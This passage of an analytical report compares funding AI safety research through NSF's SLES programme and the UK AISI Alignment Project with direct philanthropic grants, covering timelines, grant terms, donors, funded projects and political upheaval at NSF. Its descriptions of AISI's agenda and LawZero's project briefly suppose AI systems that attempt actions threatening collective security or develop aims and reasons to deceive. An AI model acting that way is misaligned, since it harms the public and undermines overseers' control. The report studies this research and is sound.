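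A better test might compare a topic NSF excluded, such as defending systems against adversaries, with one it included, such as monitoring. If NSF's choice of topics had set the agenda, academic interest should have grown faster in monitoring than in attacks on language models. By February 2025, attacks drew enough interest that the SLES investigators' own meeting devoted one of its four working groups to them. This shows that a safety subject could become respectable without a place in the NSF call, though it doesn't show which topic grew faster.

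Later government programmes are also ambiguous evidence. NSF and DARPA now fund interpretability and control through AI Forge, as one would expect if SLES had made these subjects acceptable inside the government. But AI systems had become much more capable by then, and officials had many other reasons to worry about them. To credit SLES, a donor would want evidence of a direct connection, such as program officers who designed both programmes or planning documents that cite SLES results.

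### Professors who took philanthropic money directly

By 2025, some university researchers were accepting philanthropic money for AI safety without going through a government agency. Huan Sun, an associate professor at Ohio State, for example, won two grants from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The university's data analytics institute, TDAI, announced that it was "proud" of these "competitive research grants" and noted that they were the first at Ohio State from that call. Penn's robotics laboratory had used much the same language about NSF's money two years earlier.

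Sun had already joined an AI safety programme run by another philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, to study how to protect computer-using agents from attack. TDAI's *Huan Sun Leads $10M AI Safety Initiative* (2025) says only that Schmidt Sciences had selected her to join the programme, although the headline puts her in charge of all of it. The university probably wouldn't have exaggerated her role if it thought this kind of funding embarrassing. SLES would probably have rejected her subject under its ban on security research.

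Open Philanthropy also recommended $484,000 over two years for professors at Michigan State, UC Santa Barbara and Minnesota, and three graduate students, to develop reliable ways to make an AI model forget things it has learned, according to Good Ventures' *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*. At $242,000 a year, the grant is only slightly smaller than the largest SLES Foundation award. A philanthropy can therefore fund professors at large public universities and their students through an ordinary call for proposals.

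These examples weaken the case for paying an agency to make AI safety respectable, but they don't settle it. SLES may be part of the reason Ohio State welcomed Open Philanthropy's money, especially since Ohio State researchers already had a share of a first-round SLES project. Press releases also don't mention professors who avoid philanthropic money, so these examples can't show how many there are.

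Sun's position may also be unusual. Associate professors at American universities normally have tenure, and her research on AI agents was close to what philanthropies wanted to fund. An assistant professor of control engineering who goes up for tenure in three years has a greater need for a funder the tenure committee recognizes. The agency's name probably still matters to researchers like that, and a donor could find out how much by asking a few dozen of them whether they would apply to a call for proposals under the donor's own name.

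## How long the agency route takes

An assistant professor three years from a tenure decision also needs to know how soon the money will arrive. For SLES, Open Philanthropy waited about 21 months from the start of its negotiations with NSF to the start of a first-round project, though professors waited for only part of that time.

### The SLES timeline

After about a year of negotiating and drafting, NSF posted the call for proposals on 27 February 2023 and gave researchers 88 days to apply for the first round. NSF announced the first awards on 31 October, 158 days after the deadline and 246 days after posting the call. Augusta University lists 1 December as the start date for its part of a first-round project.

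The second round seems to have been slower. The robotic car project led by Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis began on 1 October 2024, 259 days after the deadline, and CPS-VO lists the same start date for Purdue's vehicle project. Augusta's earlier project began 189 days after its deadline. The table counts days from when the call was posted, and its last row assumes that four-year projects started on the same dates as these three-year ones.

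| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 26 May 2023 (day 88) | 16 January 2024 (day 323) |
| News of an award | 31 October 2023 (day 246) | 16 September 2024 (day 567) |
| Start of a project | 1 December 2023 (day 277) | 1 October 2024 (day 582) |
| End of a three-year project | 30 November 2026 | 30 September 2027 |
| End of a four-year project | 30 November 2027 | 30 September 2028 |

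Having only two deadlines caused further delay. A professor who thought of a project on 1 June 2023 had to wait 229 days to submit it. If the project then began on 1 October 2024, it would have started 16 months after the professor thought of it. NSF also let each investigator join only one proposal per deadline, so someone with two ideas in May had to hold one back until January. A philanthropy that accepts applications at any time avoids these waits.

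### Decisions, announcements and start dates

NSF's announcement dates are a poor guide to when it decides on awards. It planned to spend $10 million on SLES in the 2023 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. If it kept to that plan, it committed the first-round money within 127 days of the deadline and announced the awards at least a month after committing the money. The second-round projects began on the first day of a fiscal year, which suggests that NSF again finished the paperwork near the end of the previous one.

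University news is an even less reliable guide to timing. Mallon's article on Pennsylvania's first-round grants appeared on 12 December 2023, six weeks after NSF's announcement. Adams reported the Illinois language model award on 16 September 2024, two weeks before the Purdue project began.

NSF's six-month target for decisions covers only part of the wait. NSF counts from the deadline until the division director acts on the program officer's recommendation. The grants office does its checks after that, so a professor can still have no money after seven months even if NSF meets its target. In the second round, the six months ended in mid-July 2024. NSF may have decided by then and taken up to 11 weeks to prepare the awards, or it may have missed its target.

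NSF also warned that proposals from new awardees might take longer. That could be a particular problem in AI safety, because small alignment non-profits are more likely than universities to be first-time NSF applicants.

Even after a project starts, new researchers may take months to arrive. American universities usually admit doctoral students for the autumn, so a student recruited with a grant that began in December 2023 would probably have arrived around September 2024, 15 months after the application deadline. Professors who already have students who need funding can start sooner.

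### NSF's record on decision times

The first SLES round was probably a little faster than average for NSF. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives these figures for all its programmes:

| Fiscal year | Average months from submission to decision | Share of proposals decided within 182 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.83 | 65% |
| 2022 | 5.80 | 66% |
| 2023 | 5.60 | 70% |
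| 2024 | 5.87 | 66% |
| 2025 | 6.49 | 55% |

In 2024, NSF took under six months on average to decide on a proposal, but about a third of proposals took longer than that. NSF used to decide a larger share within six months, 78% in 2012 (NSF 2013) and 76% in 2015 (NSF 2016).

NSF has also changed its target, lowering it from 75% of proposals to 70% in 2023 and replacing it with an average of six months from 2026. It would have met the new target in every year in the table except 2025. However, Cobb reports that NSF's leaders told the National Science Board in February 2026 that they wanted 75% of applicants to get a decision within six months. NSF didn't achieve that in any of these five years.

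The loss of staff probably contributed to the slowdown in 2025. The figures end on 30 September 2025, so they don't reflect the government shutdown that began the next day. According to Cobb, NSF has cut layers of management to speed up decisions and intends to start hiring again. But NSF took an average of 123 days to hire someone in 2025, so new staff won't clear the backlog quickly. A donor planning a programme with NSF today should probably allow more than six months for decisions.

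### The comparison with direct grants

The next table compares these times with those of direct grants. The figures for open calls by Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, are promised times, which the philanthropies may not always meet.

| Route | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SLES, first round | Deadline to announcement | 158 days |
| SLES, first round | Deadline to start of a project | 189 days |
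| SLES, second round | Deadline to start of a project | 259 days |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 safety call | Application to decision | About 2 months (aim) |
| Coefficient's capacity-building calls | Application to decision | 3 months (promise) |
| Coefficient's grant for Tsimerman's institute | First conversation to approval | 12 days |

For a professor, the best comparison is between SLES and Open Philanthropy's own open call. NSF took at most 158 days to decide SLES's first round, while Open Philanthropy aimed for about 60 days. The gap in when researchers could start spending may have been larger or smaller, because after deciding, a philanthropy also has to agree terms with the university and send the money.

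The donor's own wait differs much more, because it also includes the year of negotiation. That negotiation is largely needed only once, though. The second SLES round used the same call as the first, and a programme with ten rounds, rather than the two SLES had, would have spread that year over many more projects.

Some of the extra time is useful, because a 12-day approval leaves little room for an outside expert to find a flaw in the plan. But an expert can read a 15-page proposal in an afternoon, so most of NSF's six months is presumably spent finding reviewers, arranging panels and waiting for busy officials. A philanthropy could get outside reviews much faster if it paid reviewers to respond quickly.

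### Which research goes out of date

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 days after NSF posted the SLES call. First-round applicants had ten weeks to take the new model into account, but NSF and its donors had begun their negotiations before ChatGPT came out. The call stayed relevant because NSF had asked for general methods and named no particular model. A call for tests of the leading chatbots of 2022 would have been out of date before the first deadline.

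Tests of particular models lose their value fastest. If a team had applied in May 2023 to measure how often GPT-4 gives dangerous medical advice, started in December and worked for a year, its results would have appeared around the beginning of 2025, when many people were using newer models. Other researchers could still test those models with the team's questions, but they could infer little about the newer models from GPT-4's error rates.

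Many projects produce both short-lived and lasting results. According to NSF, the University of Virginia's first-round project looks for rare situations in which existing self-driving software fails, then improves the software to prevent the failure from happening again. Each repair matters only while people use that software, but the method for finding failures could work on later versions. Similarly, an interpretability technique may carry over to new models, even though a description it produced of one model's internal workings becomes less useful when the developer replaces that model.

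Theory and verification methods last longer. A correct proof stays correct, although engineers may stop building the kind of system it describes. The language model team at Illinois plans to calculate its safety scores from a model's output, so the method could also apply to models built after the proposal.

The benefits of teaching can last even longer, because students who learn to test safety claims on today's models can apply that skill to later ones. The two Illinois professors told Adams that they would use their findings in two existing courses and hoped to start a graduate course in autumn 2025.

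If a result loses half its value every *h* years, an extra delay of *d* years leaves 2^(−*d*/*h*) of its value. If a direct grant takes three months to reach a researcher, a second-round SLES project started about six months later than it would have with a direct grant. That delay would leave 71% of the value of a result with a half-life of one year, such as a test of a current model, and 97% of the value of a theory with a half-life of ten years.

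Counting the negotiations, the donor waited about 18 months longer for the first SLES projects to start than it would have with a direct grant. On the same assumptions, a delay that long would leave the test with only 35% of its value and the theory with 90%. The half-lives are guesses, and donors can substitute their own. The calculation slightly overstates the advantage of direct grants, because a philanthropy also needs time to write a call for proposals or find people to fund.

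Durable research can still arrive too late. If governments and companies make their most important decisions about advanced AI in 2027, as a donor might expect, a theory completed in September 2028 won't inform them, even if it stays true for decades. Some durable research may also never become useful, such as a verification method that always works on small networks but never on large language models.

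### Learning from the first round

The long timetable also made it hard for NSF and the donors to learn from the first round before choosing the second, because NSF had the first set of proposals to learn from but almost no research results. The second deadline came only 46 days after the Augusta project began. If that project's first budget period lasted a year, its first annual report was due around early September 2024, a month before second-round projects started.

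The donors could have met many of the researchers at the investigators' meeting that the ASSET Center hosted on 26 February 2025, but the projects that began in October 2024 were then less than five months old. A four-year project that ends in September 2028 has until late January 2029 to file its final report, about seven years after the negotiations began. Papers will appear before then, but a donor that wants to judge the whole programme before funding another may have to wait years or decide without the full results.

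Philanthropies making direct grants can learn faster by keeping projects short. After a six-month study, they can drop a method that failed or give a successful team more money. With three- and four-year grants, they have to rely more on choosing well at the start.

### The case for long grants

A major advantage of long projects is that they let universities hire doctoral students. A computer science doctorate in the United States usually takes around five years, so it is risky for a professor to admit a student on a six-month grant. A three-year grant covers much of the student's research and gives the professor time to find money for the rest. The Illinois team, for example, already plans to ask NSF for more support when its grant ends.

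Even a small share of an SLES award can help in this way. Augusta University received $270,913 over three years, or about $90,000 a year. At the illustrative overhead rate of 55%, that leaves about $58,000, which might pay for one doctoral student. A one-year programme such as AI Forge can pay students and postdoctoral researchers who are already at a university, but it is less suited to recruiting new ones.

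A team with a long grant risks spending four years on a plan from 2023 that no longer makes sense. SLES teams seem to have had some freedom to change their plans, since the Delaware vehicle project has mostly produced papers on explaining vision models.

A donor doesn't need an agency to make long grants, though. Open Philanthropy has supported graduate students through a two-year direct grant. A philanthropy could decide on a similar grant in two months and make it last four years, if it were willing to commit the money that far ahead.

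## The UK Alignment Project: an agency-led fund with many donors

AISI planned a much faster timetable for the Alignment Project than NSF achieved with SLES. It launched the fund on 30 July 2025 and closed applications on 10 September. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, it aimed to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November, at most 70 days after the deadline. The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, 163 days after the deadline, compared with 158 days in the first round of SLES. AISI may have told many teams months earlier, but new donors had added money by February, so it probably approved some projects late.

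The two programmes differ more in how they treat donors. Once the SLES call was published, NSF ran everything and the donors could only observe. In the Alignment Project, AISI writes the research agenda and runs the competition, but each funder may also judge the applications and set its own terms for the projects it pays for.

| | SLES | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | US universities and non-profits | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
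| First application | Project description of up to 15 pages | Three statements of up to 1,200 words in total |
| Size of award | Up to $800,000 or $1.5 million | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Length of project | Up to three or four years | 6 to 24 months in general, 4 to 6 with AISI's own money |
| Donors' part in selection | Observe only | May score applications |
| Individual feedback after rejection | Yes | No |

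### A research agenda written for many disciplines

AISI built its agenda around two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt to, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions at all. Most of the SLES projects on vehicles and power systems would have helped little with either question, because they treat failures as accidents.

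UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these questions into problems for particular disciplines, including computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and orders them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. AISI advised researchers to go straight to their own field instead of reading the whole agenda, and it welcomed good ideas that weren't on the list. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited applications from people who "may have never considered this topic before".

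This approach fits Myers's finding that scientists mostly apply for grants close to their earlier work. An economist who studies how rules and incentives shape people's behaviour can ask the same questions about AI agents without becoming a machine learning specialist. AISI tried to bring alignment closer to economists' existing work by describing it in their terms. NSF, by contrast, gave every applicant the same four sections, which suited control engineers best.

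The agenda covers some subjects in much more detail than others. AISI said this mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, and asked readers not to treat it as a ranking. Even so, it is probably easier to write a convincing proposal in a field where AISI has already set out the open problems.

AISI also accepted work that NSF had excluded. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a list of answers to applicants' questions, allows research on software and hardware security and on new kinds of threat if it is relevant to AI safety. Policy and other non-technical projects were also eligible.

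### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants began with an expression of interest. They had 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant earlier papers or other outputs.

AISI judged these applications on five criteria:

- **Relevance:** whether the project addresses the aims of the fund.
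- **Feasibility:** whether the team can carry out the plan with the time and money it asks for.
- **Innovation:** whether the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- **Actionability:** whether it will produce clear results that others can use.
- **Capacity:** whether the team has the right skills, experience and budget.

An application had to pass all five criteria, so high marks for a sound method couldn't make up for a weak connection to alignment, although they could under NSF's criteria. A proposal to keep a warehouse drone away from people in light winds would probably fail on relevance, even if its proof was good. The fourth criterion could count against abstract theory, but AISI said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work or between quick and long-term benefits.

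Each team on the shortlist then worked with a research sponsor, a specialist AISI assigned to help improve the proposal. The timetable allowed four weeks for this, until 15 October. A sponsor could narrow the research question, suggest better methods, point out risks and check that the budget matched the plan. NSF's anonymous reviewers can identify the same faults, but the applicant usually has to wait for another deadline to fix them.

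The sponsor then had no say in the final assessment, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the funding decisions. Individual funders could add their own scoring.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, for the second stage and funded 60. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%.

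Judging by these figures, the independent panel seems to have mattered less than the rules suggest. The research sponsors, not the panel, reviewed the expressions of interest for quality. Of the roughly 700 applications rejected at the first stage, some were ineligible, but the sponsors probably rejected several hundred on quality. The panel and the board then turned down only 41. AISI's specialists therefore had the most influence on the outcome, as a philanthropy's grant-makers would on a direct grant.

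The sponsors also had little time. AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, one week after the deadline. At the 1,200-word limit, 800 applications would total 960,000 words. AISI set the date before it knew how many people would apply, and shortlisting may have taken longer. A specialist can reject an irrelevant idea in minutes, but the unfamiliar ideas from other disciplines that AISI was trying to attract may need more thought.

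Applicants who failed at this stage received no individual feedback. This saved AISI a lot of work, but it left hundreds of researchers with little idea whether to improve their proposals or give up.

### Who signs the agreement and pays

A grantee's agreement is with what AISI calls "the funder(s)". The money goes directly to the university or other organisation that hosts the project, which pays any outside collaborators and takes responsibility for them. If the lead researcher moves to another university during the project, the agreement ends.

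The terms depend on the funder. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and applicants they fund must accept DSIT's standard agreement without negotiation. AISI told applicants that other funders might set different conditions.

A philanthropy in the coalition can therefore let AISI find and check a project, then fund it under its own agreement with the grantee. Amazon appears to have had a similar arrangement with NSF, paying its share separately. The philanthropy keeps more legal control than Open Philanthropy had over its gift to SLES, because it can put conditions on the money and deal directly with the grantee. But it has to handle contracts and payments, or find someone to do so. OpenAI had help administering its contribution from Renaissance Philanthropy, which AISI welcomed to the coalition at the same time.

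Private partners also made it easier to support companies. Under UK subsidy rules, a business could be ineligible for an AISI grant if it had received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support in three financial years. Universities and non-profits were generally exempt. A company could instead receive an equity investment from one of the coalition's private funders, so a start-up that was too commercial for public money might still get support.

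Grantees own the intellectual property they create, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. Letting others use it could help spread a useful safety method, but it could also benefit the AI companies in the coalition, so a researcher who hoped to sell the method would need to read the agreement carefully.

### Where the £27 million came from

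The fund launched with £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Halcyon Futures, as well as two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and 21% of the total.

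Even the original £15 million was large for this kind of research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The $12 million figure is an estimate by Transformer, an AI policy news site funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. It covers a much narrower category than the $168 million that Coefficient reported for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

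OpenAI joined after most of the selection work was over. It said its money did not influence the process and only let AISI fund more projects that had already passed review. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, and OpenAI's contribution paid for about 12 of them.

A donor that joins late has the advantage of seeing good proposals that would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy had to commit to SLES without knowing who would apply. The late donor's effect is also easier to estimate. If AISI had a ranked list and money for 48 projects, a gift that paid for 12 more would have caused those 12 to happen, unless another funder was about to step in.

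The drawback is that a late donor can't change the agenda. OpenAI may have seen this as an advantage, because it protected the company from the accusation Benkler made against Amazon, of using a public programme to frame research on its own products. That concern applies more directly to Anthropic and Amazon, which backed the fund from the start. But AISI's second question is how to build systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and an honest answer could be unwelcome to any company whose current methods fall short.

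The announcements don't break down the rest of the fund into public and private money, so a donor can't calculate the ratio between them, although it can for SLES. Some backers also offered help other than grants. Amazon supplied computing, which can be worth as much as cash to a university team that trains models but little to one that only proves theorems.

### Short projects and late payment

AISI recommended a length of 6 to 24 months for the fund's projects in general, but 4 to 6 months for projects it paid for directly. It said the shorter length was not a strict limit, but didn't explain why its recommendation was different for projects its partners paid for.

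The most likely reason is the government's financial year, which ends on 31 March. Departments normally have to spend each year's budget within the year. Under AISI's timetable, a team that received its agreement on 5 November would start by about 26 November, and a four-month project would then finish a few days before the financial year ended. When one applicant asked whether a project could start in March 2026, AISI replied that it would try to accommodate a later date if necessary, for example to fit "a future financial year". But a six-month project would have run into the next financial year even on the original timetable, so the budget cycle may be only part of the explanation.

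Applicants at AISI's webinar in August 2025 worried most about hiring. One pointed out that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit researchers, and that any delay would use up project time. Another asked whether to budget for postdoctoral researchers or only for the time of people already in the team. New professors still building a group asked if they could start later.

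AISI answered that teams could include recruitment in the timetable or ask for a later start, and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team needed to hire. But this flexibility doesn't make a short project much longer. If hiring a postdoctoral researcher takes three months, that person can work on only half of a six-month project, compared with seven-eighths of a two-year one.

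AISI's money was an even worse fit for doctoral students. Teams could spend it on students only for work within the project, and AISI did not intend to pay for a full four-year doctorate. An SLES grant, by contrast, could cover most of a student's research. AISI's own money better suited a team that already had the right people and needed several months of their time. A donor that wanted to train new researchers would have had to offer longer grants, either through the coalition or on its own.

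AISI paid monthly in arrears, so the host organisation spent the money first and claimed it back. Payment also depended on progress reports. Suppose a small non-profit wins £300,000 for six months and spends it evenly. It has spent £50,000 before it can make its first claim. If the payment takes another month to arrive, it has by then spent £100,000 of its own money. A large university can easily cover that amount until it is repaid, but a new alignment group with little in the bank may have to borrow or turn down the grant.

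AISI would consider making one payment in advance in exceptional cases. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the same payment rule for its Challenge Fund, a scheme for AI security research that opened in March 2025, so the rule seems to be AISI's usual practice rather than a response to the Alignment Project's many donors. The rule protects taxpayers from paying for work that never happens. A philanthropy that trusts a team can accept that risk and pay in advance.

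AISI covered all eligible costs, including salaries, software, computing, and overheads that directly supported the project, such as office rent and administration. It wouldn't pay for staff training because it expected teams to already have the skills they needed. This is another sign that it wanted results soon.

### The first 60 grants

The grants went to teams in eight countries, while applicants came from 42. The best alignment research may be concentrated in a few places, or AISI's specialists may have favoured institutions they knew. Comparing success rates by country and by subject would help distinguish these explanations.

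The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. AISI described three in detail.

LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of it tracks where information on the web came from and how much to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to copy bad human behaviour. Another part has two components that communicate in ordinary language, one proposing hypotheses and the other checking them, which should make the reasoning easier for people to follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it won't develop aims of its own or a reason to deceive.

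The second project comes from economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will use mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result. They will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and study what happens when a designer controls what the system remembers. A developer can delete an AI agent's record of a conversation, which is impossible with a human employee's memory and may allow new ways to control the agent's behaviour.

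At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Standard optimisers can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test whether this makes training predictable enough to steer towards an aligned solution when a simpler, misaligned one is also available.

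All three projects concern general-purpose AI, and a donor focused on alignment would probably value them more than most of the SLES projects. But AISI chose them to illustrate the range of its grants, so we can't infer from them what share of the 60 grants such a donor would want to fund. The Stanford project also raises the problem of capabilities externalities, which alignment researchers debated when NSF announced SLES. The team will test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the result will help anyone who wants to build a more powerful system.

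LawZero's grant also raises a question about independence because Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, though that doesn't mean he took part in the decision. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but in its answers to applicants it doesn't explain what advisers must do when their own organisation applies. Excluding every adviser's organisation would be simple, but the field is so small that this would also exclude some of the strongest applicants.

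### An earlier British model

AISI had divided the work differently in its first grant scheme, announced in May 2024. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* explains that two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the peer review and issued the awards, while AISI made the final choice of projects. The scheme funded research on protecting society from the effects of AI, for instance in health care, the media and critical infrastructure, rather than on making the models themselves safer. Only someone based in the UK could lead a project, though up to 30% of the money could go to partners abroad. UKRI and AISI reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random, an idea close to the lottery that Fang and colleagues proposed for the NIH. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, so the first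 phase cost at most £4 million. The Alignment Project was much larger, and AISI's own specialists, rather than UKRI's outside reviewers, did the first review.

### The missing second round

When AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. It still expected this in March, according to its website. By August, AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". AISI still expected to run other grant programmes for academics, and directed researchers to its general grants page for news.

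The notice gives no reason for the change. The change came at a bad time for rejected applicants, because AISI had encouraged them to revise their proposals and reapply. A team that spent the spring improving its application then had to look for another funder, usually without having received comments on the first version.

AISI itself had ample political support. On 24 October 2026 the British government said it would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to growing concern about cyberattacks and describes AISI as a body that tests powerful models before their release. It doesn't mention any new grants for alignment research. AISI could still use some of the money for such grants, but an agency can grow quickly without expanding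 its grant programme.

### Coefficient's grant to Resolution

Geoffrey Irving and others from the AISI team behind the Alignment Project launched the non-profit Resolution in June 2026. Coefficient's $160 million grant followed about a month later, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). AISI changed its plans for the second round around the same time, at some point between March and August. It may have been unable to run another round without these people, though neither its notice nor Resolution's announcements make that connection. There may also be another reason, such as AISI's budget or a decision to work on more urgent risks.

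Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into $108 million that is certain and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, so the certain $108 million alone is three times as large. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, whereas the Alignment Project has more than a dozen backers.

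The process took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant. AISI had given researchers the same amount of time just to send in their expressions of interest. Coefficient could move quickly partly because it had only one team to judge, and the founders had long public records. An open competition takes longer because the funder has to consider hundreds of people it has never met.

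Resolution's founders also argue against spreading alignment research across many separate teams, although that is what the Alignment Project did. They argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that progress in one area often fills a gap in another. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, while research on human oversight shows what the intervention should aim for. Researchers in the same organisation can talk every day, but separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will have only about six chances to learn from each other if superintelligence arrives in three years.

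A single organisation can also share the cost of security and engineering. Resolution wants to use AI systems to automate much of its research, which requires a lot of computing. It also expects that AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups that can't protect them, and a professor with a £450,000 grant can't build that kind of security.

The case for many small grants is that nobody yet knows which ideas will work. OpenAI gave this as a reason for supporting the Alignment Project, since independent teams can test assumptions that a large laboratory takes for granted. Resolution partly accepts this argument. It plans to let several research directors choose their own subjects and hire their own staff, and the guaranteed part of Coefficient's grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere. But those directors will report to Irving, and one funder can decide whether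 the organisation grows.

Resolution may also make it harder for other groups to hire. Its founders acknowledge that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that Resolution will compete with other groups for them. They don't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and they worry that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. The Alignment Project's university grants could pay for students and postdoctoral researchers to gain experience, but only while each project lasted.

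## What happens when government priorities change

AISI dropped the Alignment Project's second round while its own budget was growing. NSF has been through a much bigger upheaval since President Trump took office in January 2025, and most SLES projects were still running when it began. A four-year project that started in October 2024 ran for less than four months under the administration that had agreed the programme with Open Philanthropy.

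### The grants NSF ended in 2025

In 2025 NSF terminated about 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). That is about a ninth of NSF's yearly budget, but a smaller share of all the research NSF was supporting at the time, because its grants often run for several years.

Many of these projects aimed to bring more women and members of under-represented groups into science. When researchers applied to SLES in 2023, that aim could count in a proposal's favour under broader impacts, but two years later a team could lose its grant because of it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of a lawsuit over the terminations, *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*, NSF said only that the grants no longer served its "program goals or agency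 priorities" and didn't accuse the researchers of wrongdoing.

People outside NSF helped choose which grants to terminate. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages from Zachary Terrell, who worked with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. In May 2025 he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later told Congress that the White House wasn't involved in deciding which proposals NSF funds. A White House spokesperson said Kratsios had been speaking for his own office.

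A search for grants about misinformation could easily catch AI safety research. The SLES language model team at Illinois, for example, wants models to avoid giving false or misleading information. The released records don't show whether the list included any such project, because the government blacked out the names.

### Budgets, staff and leaders

Congress has protected NSF's budget better than it has protected NSF's grants. The administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress gave it $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. For 2027, the Senate's draft gives NSF a modest increase, while House appropriators want a cut of 20%, or roughly $1.75 billion, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). A stopgap law keeps spending at about the 2026 level until 11 December 2026.

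Widder (2026) concludes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF's standing in the executive branch has collapsed over 20 years, while the congressional committees that set its budget have consistently defended it. But a president may refuse to spend money that Congress has provided. The administration declined to spend $234 million of NSF's 2025 budget for research facilities, according to *FY2026 National Science Foundation*, a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics.

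AI has fared better than most subjects. The administration made it one of three priorities in the same 2026 request that proposed the deep cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. In July 2026 Kratsios said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, yet the government was pledging $5 billion to bring AI into scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That money is for using AI in science, a different aim from making AI safe.

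NSF also lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. Panchanathan, the director who announced the first SLES awards, resigned that April. Brian Stone, the chief of staff, has done the director's job since then but plans to leave at the end of 2026. In November a Senate committee cancelled its vote on Jim O'Neill, Trump's choice for director. Any vote will probably wait for the next Senate, which Democrats will control, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

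These departures weaken a donor's position because NSF's memorandum has no legal force and relies on the goodwill of the agency's officials. The administration has also dismantled NSF's oversight board, as FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote* notes, so donors have one fewer place to take complaints.

NSF is also closing its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The directorate gives out about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal grants in those fields, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. Researchers sued in November 2026 to stop the closure. In its agenda, AISI invited economists and cognitive scientists to work on alignment. An American donor who wanted to copy that approach through NSF would now struggle to find a partner there.

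### Political review of grants

In August 2025 Trump signed an executive order that gave political appointees a larger role in reviewing federal grants and told agencies to write terms that make grants easier to end. The White House budget office then proposed government-wide rules to expand political review. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on federal spending, reports that Congress has temporarily blocked the rules through the same stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Senior members of both parties want to extend the protection for at least some scientific grants. In September the White House backed away from a separate plan to give appointees more control over NIH grants after both parties objected.

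If the block lapses, the agency route could lose one of its main attractions. The SLES donors gave up any vote on awards in return for having scientists make the decisions. Under the proposed rules, a political appointee might overrule those scientists, and the donor would still have no vote.

The administration has also tried to cap indirect costs, though courts had rejected the caps as of early 2026, according to AIP. University associations have proposed a different way to calculate indirect costs, which Congress may consider for 2027. A cap would have helped donors at the universities' expense. With a 15% cap, for example, about $870,000 of a $1 million award would be left for research, close to what a low foundation rate leaves.

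### What the courts have decided

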